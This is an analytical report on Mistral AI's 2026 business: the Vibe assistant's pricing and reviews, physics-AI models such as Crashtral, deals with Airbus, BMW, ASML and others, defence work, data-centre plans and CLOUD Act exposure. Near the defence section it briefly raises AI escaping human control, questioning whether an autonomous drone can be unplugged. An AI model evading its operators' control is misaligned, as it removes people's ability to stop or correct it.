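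One of The Decoder's main objections was that Mistral stated message limits as multiples. The company said that Pro allowed up to six times as many messages as the free plan, but not how many the free plan allowed. TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review* put the free allowance at about 25 messages a day. Six times that is 150, which matches the number of Flash answers on Pro, so the estimate may well be right, but customers shouldn't have to work this out themselves.

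A company could also end up paying more than the subscription price if a few of its programmers run long tasks, since agents use so many tokens. According to Mistral's *Subscription*, each plan includes a monthly allowance that Vibe Code shares with Studio and the API developers use to call Mistral's models. Once the allowance runs out, further use can stop until the next month unless the company has agreed to pay by the token.

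### Early tests and rival agents

The German technology site heise online tried Vibe on 29 May, the day after the launch. Its article *Mistral Vibe* (2026) reports that the web version of Code Mode wasn't publicly available yet, although Mistral had announced it as live. The command-line tool and VS Code extension were available.

Heise also found that internal-comms, a built-in Work Mode skill with templates for newsletters and other company messages, couldn't use connectors to fetch the information it needed. An employee would have had to collect the week's news and give it to Vibe, which is much of the work of writing a newsletter. This was a simple test of what Mistral was promising, an agent that gathers information from a company's applications and writes something useful with it, but it covered one skill on one day and is little evidence about other skills.

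TechRadar's later and longer test was more favourable. Its reviewer, Ritoban Mukherjee, used the Pro plan for several weeks and was surprised by how efficiently Work Mode handled complicated research. It gathered material from connected sources and drafted a document in one run. In Code Mode, Vibe wrote and tested a simple link between two pieces of software and prepared a pull request, though Mukherjee had to step in twice. The review doesn't give a success rate or compare Vibe with rivals on the same tasks.

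Mukherjee also liked a setting that stops Mistral from training its models on what a user types, and thought it unusual at this price. The user has to switch it on, and since Pro has no admin tools, a company with 20 Pro accounts would probably have to rely on each employee to do so.

Few of Vibe's functions were unusual in May 2026. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code already offered cloud coding agents, and that the code editor Cursor could run groups of them. Since December 2025, Claude users had been able to start coding sessions from Slack, a workplace messaging service, in a preview that Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack* describes. Before the summit, Anthropic also offered scheduled tasks in Cowork, its agent for office work. These could run hourly, while Vibe's could run at most once a day.

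Microsoft and Google had a different advantage, since their assistants are part of office software many companies already use. Mukherjee advised companies that rely heavily on Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace against buying Vibe, because its links to those programs were less developed.

TechRadar called Vibe the cheapest premium assistant from a major provider. The Enterprise plan also offers large organisations private deployment and custom models, which fit Mistral's promise of control better than anything in Work Mode or Code Mode. Companies happy to use an American cloud had less reason to choose Vibe.

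### Changes up to December 2026

On 22 September Mistral began merging Chat into Work. According to Mistral's *Vibe*, users now set a switch to "fast" for a quick reply or "think" for a longer task, instead of choosing a mode first. The change brings Vibe closer to the single agent Mistral promised in May, although Code remains separate.

Individual and Team accounts moved first. Enterprise customers can choose when to switch within a six-month period. Vibe replaces Le Chat's "Agents", assistants that users had set up for particular purposes, with skills. According to Mistral's *Get started with Work*, the research function is now a skill too, and Le Chat's tool for running code has become a sandbox for paying users. A company that built many Agents may have to rewrite them.

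Programmers gained a desktop app, Vibe Desktop, which runs local and cloud sessions. Mistral's *Choose CLI, VS Code, web, or Desktop sessions* describes it as the fourth way to use Vibe Code, after the terminal, VS Code and the web. All four share a core engine, but their tools and prompts can differ. Programmers can also use Vibe in other editors through a shared protocol.

Mistral had said that users would be able to start coding sessions from Slack in June, but in late November its *Vibe Code Web for Slack* still described the feature as being in "progressive rollout" and available "soon". When a programmer mentions Vibe in a conversation about a bug, Vibe is meant to read the conversation, find the right repository and reply with a link to a new session. This would save the programmer from explaining the bug again, but Anthropic had offered much the same feature almost a year earlier.

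Mistral also connected Vibe more closely to Studio, its developer platform. Since November, a team can describe a business process in Vibe and have it generate, test and deploy an automated workflow whose code the team can inspect. Developers can also make the applications they build in Studio available inside Vibe, so other employees can use them without learning a new system. This is one of the clearer benefits of owning several layers of the stack.

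Mistral has published little about how many people use Vibe. In its November announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Mistral Release Notes* (2026), the company mentions "millions of Mistral Vibe sessions each week" but not how many people use the product or how many of them pay. Two million weekly sessions could come from 100,000 people starting 20 each. The figure also doesn't separate quick questions from long tasks, so it isn't evidence that people have moved from chatting with Mistral's assistant to giving it work.

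## What did Mistral offer Airbus, BMW and other manufacturers?

Vibe is for office staff and programmers. Mensch told the summit audience that other kinds of engineers were "underserved" by AI, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026). A coding agent can test its work within minutes, but when an engineer changes the shape of a wing, a computer may need hours or weeks to calculate the airflow around it. An AI agent working on the wing would have to wait for that result.

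Mistral for Industrial Engineering is meant to shorten that wait. Its language models can read specifications and operate engineering software, and its physics AI predicts how a design will behave. For example, an engineer might ask for a lighter bracket that can still carry a certain load. The language model proposes shapes, the physics model predicts how each one bends, and the language model uses the predictions to propose better ones. The engineer then checks the result.

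### What Mistral bought with Emmi AI

The physics half of the offer came mainly from Emmi AI, which began in Linz, Austria. In April 2025 it raised €15 million, which Emmi AI (2026) calls the largest seed round ever for an Austrian start-up. Mistral agreed to buy it 13 months later for an undisclosed price. Emmi's chief scientist recalls in *Building the Frontier Lab for Industrial Engineering* (Brandstetter, 2026) that teaching neural networks to solve physical equations was "a niche pursuit" when he started more than six years earlier.

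Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) lists the work Emmi brought with it. One of Emmi's models, AB-UPT, predicts airflow around cars and aircraft and can handle 140 million points in the surrounding air on a single GPU. Another, NeuralDEM, simulates how grains and powders move through industrial equipment.

Emmi had already published much of this research, including code that anyone can use, so rivals can build on the same methods. Mistral's advantage lies more in the people who invented those methods and in its access to manufacturers' private data.

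### How physics AI works

Engineers normally test a design on a computer before they build it. They divide the object, or the air around it, into millions of small cells, and a program called a solver uses the equations of physics to calculate what happens in each one. The results are detailed, but each new shape requires another long calculation. Mistral (2026) argues that engineers therefore try a handful of designs when they should be trying thousands.

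Physics AI learns from the solver's results and then does most of the work in its place:

1. Computing examples: the solver calculates the behaviour of many designs, which differ in shape, material or conditions such as speed.
2. Training: the model receives each design as input and predicts the result. Training adjusts its parameters to bring the predictions closer to the solver's answers.
3. Prediction: the model estimates the behaviour of new designs in seconds each. It gives a value for every point, such as the pressure across a whole wing, and not just one overall score.
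4. Checking: engineers run the solver on the most promising designs. They can add these results to the training data and repeat the process.

Such a model is also called a surrogate because it stands in for the solver. Mistral stresses that it is not a language model trained on physics texts. It has a different architecture, and engineers judge it by how closely its results match the solver's.

Mistral also concedes that physics AI is "not a replacement for first-principles solvers in every regime". It recommends using physics AI for most of the repeated trials during design, and solvers for verification and unusual cases.

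### When physics AI saves time

An example with invented numbers shows when physics AI saves solver time. Suppose a team wants to compare 200 versions of a car's front end, and the solver needs 10 hours for each. Computing them all takes 200 × 10 = 2,000 solver hours. With physics AI, the team runs the solver on 100 designs to train the model, has the model predict all 200, and checks the best five with the solver. That takes (100 + 5) × 10 = 1,050 solver hours, a little over half as many.

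To find the break-even point, let *N* be the number of designs to compare, *T* the number of training runs, *C* the number of checks and *h* the hours per run. The two methods cost the same when:

*N* × *h* = (*T* + *C*) × *h*, so *N* = *T* + *C*

In the example, the break-even point is 105 designs. A team with fewer designs is better off using the solver, however slow it is, because *h* cancels out. The formula leaves out the computing needed to train the model. If training took as much computing as 100 solver hours, the break-even point would rise to 115.

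The savings grow quickly with the number of designs. For 2,000 designs, the solver alone would take 20,000 hours, while physics AI would still take 1,050 hours if the same training runs and checks were enough. A later project on a similar car might need only the five checks, or 50 hours. A manufacturer with a large archive of old simulations could save even more because it already has training data.

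However, some models need far more than 100 examples. Emmi's researchers published a set of about 30,000 simulations of aircraft wings. If a model needed all of them, it would break even only after about 30,000 designs, so it would have to serve many projects. Manufacturers could split the simulations among themselves and share the results, but many of Mistral's customers chose Mistral because they want to keep their data private.

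### Why errors matter in crashes and flight

A solver can apply the laws of physics to a shape no one has tried. A physics AI model has only learned from examples, so it may be badly wrong about a design that differs from them, and its output may give no sign of the error.

This is a particular problem in crashes, where a small change can have a large effect. A beam at the front of a car might absorb energy by folding like an accordion, but a slightly thinner one might buckle sideways. If every beam in the training data folded neatly, the model will probably predict that the thinner one does too. When a plane flies near the speed of sound, shock waves form on its wings, and a small change in speed or angle can move them. Emmi built its set of wing simulations partly because older sets mostly covered flat cross-sections and missed such effects in three dimensions.

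Checking the best designs with a solver reduces the danger but doesn't remove every error. The check will probably catch a bad design that the model overrated, but the team will never find out about a good design that the model underrated, because no one checks it. Picking the top five of 200 also tends to favour overrated designs, so some of them will probably do worse in the solver than predicted.

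Mistral's *Manufacturing* refers to the use of full-detail results and evidence from physical tests to approve a finished product. A carmaker can therefore use physics AI to help choose which prototype to crash-test, but still has to carry out the test.

Mistral's first large physics model since the summit is Mistral Crash Dynamics, or "Crashtral", which it introduced on 3 December 2026, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*. The model predicts in seconds how a car's structure deforms in a frontal impact, and Mistral says it works across different vehicles. If so, a carmaker could start from Crashtral and need fewer training runs of its own, which would ease the cost problem.

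Mistral describes Crashtral's accuracy as "millimeter-scale". That seems precise enough for comparing designs, though the average error can be small even when the model is far off for the few cars where a part fails unexpectedly. The model is an early preview. Mistral plans to release its weights in January 2027, which would let engineers elsewhere compare it with their own solvers.

In October 2026, Mistral also announced that it would work with Nvidia on public benchmarks and open datasets for engineering AI. These would help buyers compare Mistral's physics models with those of its competitors. *Mistral signs Airbus and BMW as it brings AI to manufacturing*, by Berthelot and Mackenzie, names one competitor, the British company PhysicsX, which also builds AI simulation software for industry.

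### Airbus

Airbus signed the broadest agreement, a five-year deal covering its civil and military businesses. It can run the models on its own premises, in "trusted clouds" or wherever else suits it and its customers (Airbus, 2026). The deal also guarantees Airbus influence over Mistral's product plans and access to its leading researchers. A much larger AI company might be less willing to offer that to a single customer.

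Airbus listed four areas of work. In engineering, it wants to use physics AI to run faster simulations and improve aircraft parts. It also wants to automate work on technical documents, put small models on board aircraft and spacecraft to recognise objects, and give its defence business tools for coding and for investigating cyberattacks.

The first uses at Airbus have more to do with language than physics. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reported in June that an Airbus AI specialist expected documentation and pilot assistance to come first. Airbus chief executive Guillaume Faury explained the need for help with documents at the Paris Air Forum on 22 June, where he appeared with Mensch. Every new aircraft needs an enormous number of manuals and certification papers, he said, and Airbus largely starts from scratch each time (*Airbus and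 Mistral AI*, 2026, translated transcript). People make many mistakes in this work and spend a lot of time correcting them. Airbus wants AI to write the drafts and its experts to validate them.

When asked about results, Faury said, "We don't have productivity gains yet." He said Airbus had tried many uses of generative AI since ChatGPT appeared and had probably spent more than it gained. It was now focusing on fewer projects, and he expected some of those to fail too. He was speaking less than four weeks after the deal, but he said the companies had been working together for a year or two. His answer is good evidence because he had strong reason to praise the partnership, with Mensch sitting next to him.

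Mensch replied that gains come first in customer support and maintenance, often within one or two quarters. Design takes longer because a company has to change how it works and slow simulations delay the work.

He also said Mistral staffs such projects with dedicated teams that spend "100% of their time" with the customer's experts, since Mistral knows AI but not aerospace. At Airbus these are called "pizza teams", and each has three people from Mistral, three from Airbus's technical side and three from the business concerned.

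Fifty customers with teams as large as CMA CGM's, which has around twenty Mistral engineers, would take up Mistral's entire staff.

In November, Airbus extended the partnership to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). The May agreement already included cyber investigations for the military, so this looks more like an expansion of existing plans than a new direction.

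### BMW

BMW wants a "Large Industry Model", its term for AI trained on engineering data from a particular industry, and is starting with crash simulation. BMW runs thousands of virtual crashes a week and has more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results, according to Fischer in *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*.

BMW Group (2026) mostly describes a model that helps engineers understand simulations they have already run, whereas the model in the worked example replaces some simulations. BMW's model should show engineers where a structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress and which oddities deserve a closer look. Mistral's summit summary likewise mentions "multimodal reasoning models", which suggests a model that can discuss engineering data as well as process it. Such a model would save engineers' time but not necessarily solver hours.

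BMW's archive would also be excellent training data for a surrogate model, and Crashtral shows that Mistral can now build one for crashes. But even a petabyte of data on cars BMW has already designed may be a poor guide to a new material or an unusual body shape.

BMW's July article calls AI a "copilot" for engineers and describes the project as a starting point for other parts of vehicle development, but gives no results.

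### ASML and the "120 times faster" claim

ASML took a stake of about 11 per cent in Mistral in 2025. Its machines print chips around the clock, and each hour of downtime is costly for the chipmaker. In a video at the summit, an ASML representative said that the company and Mistral had developed a way to diagnose faults that was "120 times faster with a similar accuracy".

The system reads a machine's logs and service records and looks for the cause of a fault. It is one of ASML's first uses of Mistral's technology, along with tools that write product documentation and agents that check software, according to Mistral (2026). A language model suits this work because a machine can produce terabytes of data and an engineer can read only a small part of it.

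To assess the claim, one would need to know how long diagnosis used to take, how many faults ASML tested, how difficult they were, how it measured accuracy and which part of the job became faster. If a machine is down for ten hours and engineers spend four of them finding the fault, making diagnosis 120 times faster would cut those four hours to two minutes. The repair would still take six hours, so the outage would be about 40 per cent shorter, a valuable reduction but much smaller than the one in diagnosis time.

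Two weeks later, ASML (2026) published a much lower figure. In early pilots, AI had identified "certain sub-system errors more than 70% faster" while matching engineers' accuracy. If that means 70 per cent less time, a ten-hour diagnosis would take three hours, compared with five minutes at 120 times the speed.

The two figures may come from different tests, or the larger one may cover only a single step. Parameter, a news site, had reported in May that ASML's diagnoses had gone from several hours to eight minutes. That doesn't settle the matter, because eight minutes is 120 times faster only if the old method took 16 hours. The 70 per cent figure is safer to use, since ASML put it in writing and said which kind of errors it meant. Mistral now also uses it on its page for manufacturers.

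ASML is also closer than BMW to using AI for design itself. It says AI has helped its engineers explore more than 12,000 component designs, but does not say how many were better than the old ones or were used in a machine. Another project adjusts chip patterns before printing to correct for distortions from the printing process. ASML completed an early validation of this with a customer in January 2026. It had already used AI for such corrections for over ten years, so Mistral is improving an established method.

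### EDF and CMA CGM

EDF and CMA CGM mainly want language models. Under EDF's five-year agreement, chat agents will search the "technical memory" of all of France's nuclear power stations and EDF's construction sites. The agents are for maintenance workers and engineers, including those preparing the EPR2, EDF's next type of reactor. EDF (2026) says it keeps ownership of the data, which stays in its own data centres or a sovereign cloud.

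A technician might ask how another plant dealt with the same leaking valve fifteen years ago. This is a sensible use, because the answer may be in a report that no one at the technician's plant has read. The agreement excludes plant control systems, so a wrong answer can't directly change how a reactor runs. It could still mislead a technician, so the agent should show the original document along with its answer.

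CMA CGM's customer service handles more than 54 million requests a year, which gives the agents on its MAIA platform plenty of routine work. AI already answers questions about where a shipment is and passes harder cases to staff.

Mistral is only one of CMA CGM's AI suppliers. In its notice about the summit, CMA CGM says its employees also use Microsoft Copilot, and it has a partnership with Google. Its agreement with Mistral is worth €100 million over five years. Maritime Professional's *CMA CGM to Use AI to Boost Productivity* (2025) reported that this brought the group's total spending on AI to €500 million, so Mistral's share is about a fifth.

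### Defence

Defence brings in 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). That would be €20 million to €30 million of the €200 million Mistral earned in 2025. Mistral has active contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg.

Mensch described two kinds of military work at the Paris Air Forum. In one, AI combines reports and sensor data from different parts of a battlefield to help commanders make decisions. In the other, onboard AI lets drones and other equipment act more independently. He said that Mistral studies soldiers' work closely before deciding what to build, much as it does with civilian customers.

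Sovereignty matters more in defence than in industry, because a foreign supplier could cut off access during a conflict. Großwald's *Airbus Partners With Mistral AI for Sovereign Models* (2026), a defence newsletter's analysis, argues that Airbus could have bought more capable American models but accepted weaker ones in return for control over access and data. It calls this a defensible bet for military and confidential work. The case is strongest where a model has to run behind the customer's own firewall, which rules out better models that can't.

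Mistral leaves decisions about military use to its customers. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mensch told AFP, arguing that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy to make them than a technology supplier. Anthropic, by contrast, tried to stop the American government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a legal fight with the Pentagon.

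Mensch has a point about legitimacy, since a ministry, unlike Mistral, answers to a parliament. But a ministry also needs to know when a model is likely to fail, and the company that trained the model usually knows more about that. Mistral gives the French forces tools for evaluating its models. Mensch also accepted that the company is responsible for choosing its customers, so it makes at least one ethical decision about how armies use its technology.

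He was less convincing when AFP asked about AI escaping human control, saying that Mistral always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them". That is true of a server in a data centre, but harder to guarantee for a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

### What the contracts leave out

The EDF, BMW and Airbus announcements gave no financial amounts, contract volumes or deployment timetables. ActuIA objected to this and contrasted them with a French public-sector contract, led by the state investor Caisse des Dépôts, that has a published ceiling of €140 million.

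The size of the Airbus deal depends heavily on undisclosed terms. Airbus is buying licences for every Mistral product, but these could cover a few hundred users or most of its workforce. A five-year agreement could include a fixed annual payment or only set prices for whatever Airbus orders. Companies often keep such terms secret for good commercial reasons. At €100 million, CMA CGM's deal with Mistral is substantial, but it may not be typical, because CMA CGM was an early investor in Mistral and may have been readier than most to commit.

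Mistral's later statements have the same weakness. When it introduced Crashtral, Mistral said ten leading manufacturers, including five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies, had chosen it as their partner for engineering AI in 2026. The customer list is impressive for a company that bought its physics team in May, but "chosen" could mean anything from a small pilot to a contract like CMA CGM's.

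## Which data centres is Mistral building, and how independent do they make it?

BNP Paribas runs Mistral's models on its own machines, and Airbus can do the same. Other customers don't have enough chips, and Mistral itself needs thousands to train new models. It set up Mistral Compute, its data-centre business, to meet both needs from inside Europe. At the launch in June 2025, Mistral argued that ownership of AI infrastructure should not be "restricted to two or three powerful companies".

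By December 2026 Mistral had plans for four sites. At each one another company provides the building, and Mistral fills it with chips.

| Site | Power | Purpose | Who provides the building | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 44 MW | Training and inference | Eclairion (French) | Running, probably since February 2026; progress of the latest expansion unclear |
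| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW | Inference | Digital Realty (American) | Due by the end of September 2026; opening unconfirmed |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW at first | Mainly large-scale model development | EcoDataCenter (Swedish) | Due in 2027 |
| Fouju, south-east of Paris | 96 MW, with room to grow to 200 MW | Training and inference | Campus AI, a joint venture that includes Mistral | Due in early 2028 |

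### Bruyères-le-Châtel

Mistral announced its first site in February 2025. Eclairion, which designs data centres for densely packed chips, was to provide the building. The cloud company Fluidstack was to help assemble the machine, which AIwire's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deploy High-Density AI Supercomputer in France for Mistral* (2025) called the largest GPU supercomputer in Europe. Fluidstack's role is now unclear. Laurent (2026) writes in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* that Mistral no longer names its industrial partners for the project and that Fluidstack has reportedly turned from France to the United States.

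In March 2026 seven banks lent Mistral $830 million (€722 million) for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at Bruyères. The loan works out at roughly $60,000 per chip, but it also covers installation, operation and maintenance. Patience, the Futurum analyst, gives the loan as €830 million, which overstates it by about 15 per cent.

Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, calls the loan Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of GPU infrastructure. In such a loan, the lenders rely mainly on the project's own assets and income for repayment and have only a restricted claim on the rest of the company, so Mistral is better protected if the data centre loses money. The banks had to believe that the chips would earn back the loan before they became outdated. Five of the seven banks are French, and none is American.

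Accounts conflict on when the Bruyères site began operating. The day after the summit, W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) referred to an "existing 40 MW training site". But Linklaters gave the start as the second quarter of 2026, and heise's *European AI Autonomy*, citing Reuters, reported the same quarter for Mistral's first data centre. In June, Nvidia wrote that Mistral "is building" the 44 MW site, but also that a first deployment of 18,000 GB200s, the generation before the GB300, was already running.

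The most likely explanation is that the chips came in two batches. According to Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*, GB200 racks arrived in July 2025, went into production use in February 2026 and served their first outside customers in March. The GB300s began to arrive in December 2025. This timeline doesn't name the site, but The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* placed the 18,000 chips in Essonne, the French department that includes Bruyères. So the site probably began production use in February 2026 with the GB200s, and the second-quarter date probably applies to the GB300s that the banks financed.

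An announcement from VAST Data (2026), a New York company whose software manages the data on Mistral Compute, supports this reading. On the day of the summit, the company wrote that its product was already in production there and that the GB300 capacity was coming online. Mistral now lists GB300s among the chips it rents out, so at least some are presumably working, but it hasn't published how many.

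### Les Ulis

In its summit summary, Mistral AI said Les Ulis would give it "direct control over capacity" and didn't mention a landlord. On the same day, Digital Realty (2026) announced that it would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus. Digital Realty is a New York-listed American company with more than 300 data centres worldwide.

The site Mistral describes is almost certainly Digital Realty's in Les Ulis. Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) places Digital Realty's 10 MW there and says it is for inference, so the power, place and purpose match Mistral's description. If they are the same site, "direct control" must mean that Mistral controls the machines inside a rented building. That control is still useful because Mistral can decide whose requests its own chips process first.

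The campus also suits inference. Many companies and network operators already have equipment there, so requests and answers travel only a short distance. Distance hardly matters for training, because nobody is waiting for a reply, so Mistral can put that work wherever it finds power and space.

It is unclear whether Les Ulis opened on time. The timeline on Mistral's cloud page doesn't list it, but the timeline has no entries after March 2026, so its absence is weak evidence of a delay. In June, Gerut reported in Fortune that Mistral had 50 MW of its own computing "due this summer". This fits a total of about 40 MW at Bruyères and 10 MW at Les Ulis, but it was only a plan and doesn't show whether Les Ulis opened on time.

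### Borlänge and Fouju

Mistral announced a €1.2 billion investment in Sweden in February 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Rallies' *Microsoft-Backed Mistral Allocates €1.2 Billion for Swedish AI Data Center* reports that EcoDataCenter will host the data centre in Borlänge, and that the site will run on renewable energy and use Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows the GB300. The site will start with 23 MW in 2027, according to heise.

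Fouju is a much larger project, and Mistral is only one participant. In May 2025 the Emirati investment fund MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia formed a joint venture to build Europe's largest AI campus there (École Polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*, 2025). They want it to reach 1,400 MW. The French grid operator RTE has agreed to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026).

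Mistral has secured 96 MW of this, which could rise to 200 MW, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The 96 MW is 40 per cent of the first 240 MW, but even 200 MW would be only a seventh of the full campus. Reports that credit Mistral with a 1.4 GW data centre therefore greatly overstate its share.

The campus also needs local support. It would cost €50 billion and be built in Fouju, which has 650 inhabitants. AFP reported in June 2026 that the regional environment authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary" and that some residents were worried (*France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, Terra Daily). If objections or the grid connection delay the campus, Mistral's share will be late too.

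### How far the capacity goes

If the 13,800 GB300 chips at Bruyères use all of the site's 44 MW, each gets about 3.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the 10 MW at Les Ulis could power about 3,100 chips. Laurent points out that Mistral hasn't disclosed how much of the 44 MW the GB300s will use. If they share it with the 18,000 older chips, the average falls to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip and Les Ulis could power about 7,200, so 3,100 is a cautious estimate.

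Bruyères and Les Ulis together total 54 MW, which is 27 per cent of the 200 MW that Mistral plans for the end of 2027 and 5.4 per cent of the 1 GW it plans for 2030. Euronews compares 200 MW to two of the largest data centres that cloud companies build, so even the 2027 target is modest by the standards of Mistral's American rivals.

Borlänge's first phase would raise the total to 77 MW. Fouju opens a few months too late to count towards the 2027 target of 200 MW, so Mistral would need another 123 MW from an expansion in Sweden or from elsewhere.

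The 200 MW target is easier to meet if signed contracts count. Linklaters says Mistral aims to "secure" 200 MW, while Nvidia says it aims to have 200 MW of capacity. With the 96 MW at Fouju, Mistral has already secured 173 MW, and expanding there as far as the site allows would take it well past 200 MW. A customer who needs chips in 2027 needs to know how many megawatts will be running by then.

The money is easy to confuse as well. The €4 billion is the cost of Mistral's announced building programme in France and Sweden, and the March loan helps to pay for it. Mensch's larger figure of €10 billion is a forecast of spending. His own cost estimate helps to show the difference. He told a French parliamentary inquiry that 1 GW of AI capacity requires about $50 billion over five years, according to the Luxembourg business magazine Paperjam. That is $50 million per megawatt, so at W.Media's exchange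 rate:

- €4 billion, or $4.6 billion, would pay for about 92 MW, slightly more than the 77 MW planned for Bruyères, Les Ulis and the first phase of Borlänge.
- €10 billion, or $11.5 billion, would pay for about 230 MW, slightly more than the 2027 target.
- The full gigawatt would cost almost eleven times as much as the €4 billion programme.

These comparisons are rough, since prices differ between sites and chip generations, but they suggest that the 2030 target depends on far more money than is in the current programme. Mensch gave the inquiry a target date of 2029, while Mistral's cloud page now lists 2030.

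### Microsoft as a tenant

The largest known customer for this capacity is Microsoft, a US company. On 21 July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a "multibillion-dollar agreement" under which Microsoft will use part of Mistral's European capacity and Mistral will add thousands of Vera Rubin chips. They gave no exact sum, but even $2 billion would equal more than 40 per cent of the €4 billion programme.

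Microsoft needs more computing capacity in Europe to meet demand for its services, and Mistral needs income it can count on before it builds. In *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties*, Patience (2026) reports that Microsoft likened its role to that of an anchor tenant, the large store in a shopping centre whose lease persuades banks to finance the rest of the building. However, Patience also reports that Microsoft's commitment is tied to how fast Nvidia produces its Vera Rubin chips and is not a fixed multi-year contract. If the chips are late, Microsoft's payments to Mistral may be late too.

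The companies also didn't say where the new chips will go. Reuters reported that customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, will be able to build software in Mistral's French data centres (Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). But the chips known to be at Bruyères are older models, Fouju won't open until 2028, and the site planned for Vera Rubin is in Sweden. Mensch declined to give Reuters details.

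Microsoft already owned shares in Mistral and received no new ones under the agreement. Its influence comes from being a very large customer. If Mistral builds data centres because of Microsoft's orders and Microsoft later moves its work elsewhere, Mistral will have to find other tenants quickly or pay for idle chips.

### Selling capacity in advance

In August five European organisations signed up for European Compute Units, committing themselves to computing capacity most of which Mistral hadn't yet built. The five were ASML, CMA CGM, the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts.

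Lacroix said that the buyers commit for around five years and can't leave early, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral can show these commitments to banks when it applies for loans. The buyers take on the risk of delays at sites that Stanciuc describes as "mostly still drawings". Judging by what is public, their commitment to Mistral is firmer than Microsoft's.

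Mistral described the buyers as an anchor group whose combined demand would support building "at a scale no participant could secure alone". This is a good argument for pooling orders, because a single company that needs 5 MW can't persuade anyone to build a large data centre, but forty such companies could together fill one of 200 MW.

The orders are weaker evidence of demand in the wider market, because several buyers have other reasons to support Mistral. ASML and CMA CGM have invested in Mistral, and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, which wants a national AI company to succeed. The orders from Amadeus and Capgemini may therefore better indicate what an ordinary large company would pay for.

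### Which governments can demand the data

All four sites are in the European Union, so data can stay on European soil. That doesn't settle whose authorities can obtain it.

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. US investigators had a warrant for emails that the company stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that an American warrant didn't apply there. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order, which the provider can sometimes challenge. European data-protection law restricts such transfers, so the provider may face conflicting duties.

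The location of the server therefore matters less than whether American courts have jurisdiction over a company and whether that company controls the data. These two facts lead to different answers for Mistral's landlord, its largest tenant and Mistral itself.

Digital Realty is clearly subject to American courts, but it probably doesn't control the data. It provides space, power, cooling and network connections, and such a landlord normally can't read what is on its tenants' machines. Mistral also advertises encryption of stored data with keys that customers can supply. An American order to Digital Realty would therefore be unlikely to produce readable data.

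An American landlord creates a different risk, that the service could be interrupted. If Washington imposed sanctions that barred American companies from serving a customer or country, Digital Realty would have to comply, and Mistral might need to move machines or workloads to another site. This is unlikely in France today. But customers who buy sovereign computing are paying for protection against unlikely events, so they would want to know that an American company owns the building.

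Renting capacity to Microsoft shouldn't expose the data of Mistral's other customers, as long as Mistral keeps their systems separate. Companies that use Mistral's machines through Azure may be more exposed, because Microsoft may control their accounts and data even though Mistral owns the chips. ServerNews' *Microsoft и Mistral обменяются моделями и ИИ-инфраструктурой в Европе* (2026) reports that Microsoft has admitted it can't fully guarantee data sovereignty if American authorities make a request. Dastin describes the July agreement as giving regulated industries an alternative to US-controlled infrastructure. Azure customers would get Mistral's hardware, but the service running on it may still be under US control.

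A company worried about the CLOUD Act could instead buy directly from Mistral. It could also use Azure Local, a version of Azure that runs on the customer's own hardware. Microsoft now offers it with Mistral's models and no outside connection, which prevents Microsoft from retrieving the customer's data. This American product may therefore protect confidential data better than a European cloud does.

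Patience's claim in May that Mistral has "no CLOUD Act exposure" is too strong. Mistral has an office in San Francisco and lets customers choose to have requests processed in the United States, and American courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business there. Its exposure is surely lower than Microsoft's, since its headquarters, management and main data centres are in Europe. American investors hold less than 30 per cent of its shares, according to Paperjam, and a minority shareholding doesn't normally give an investor control of customers' data.

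Subcontractors are another possible route, since Mistral's regional service still allows some transfers outside the chosen region. TheNote, a site that summarises news articles, reports that Mistral plans another service that would run entirely on infrastructure the company controls. If so, its current European service still relies partly on infrastructure that others control.

### Who runs the machines

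Mistral has gained the most independence in operating its own chips. Its staff decide which work runs where, fix faults and set priorities when demand is high.

In June 2026, the American government paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. Patience describes the suspension as brief and linked to changes in export controls. European companies that had built products on those models could do little about it. A company using an open-weight Mistral model on Mistral's chips in France would not have lost access under such an order, because neither the model nor the service would have come from an American company.

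Mistral still uses software from an American company, VAST Data, to store Mistral Compute's data, move it between systems and control who can use it. VAST argued in its announcement that sovereignty "is ultimately exercised at the data layer", the layer it sells to Mistral. Mistral operates the software, so using it doesn't mean that VAST can read customers' files. But Mistral depends on VAST for updates and repairs, and replacing a storage system that serves thousands of working chips would be slow and risky.

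Mistral also had not moved all of its work into its own data centres by the summit. VAST referred to the "leading AI clouds" that Mistral relies on for training and research. Mistral may keep using these clouds even after its own sites are complete, because a large training run can need many extra chips for a few months.

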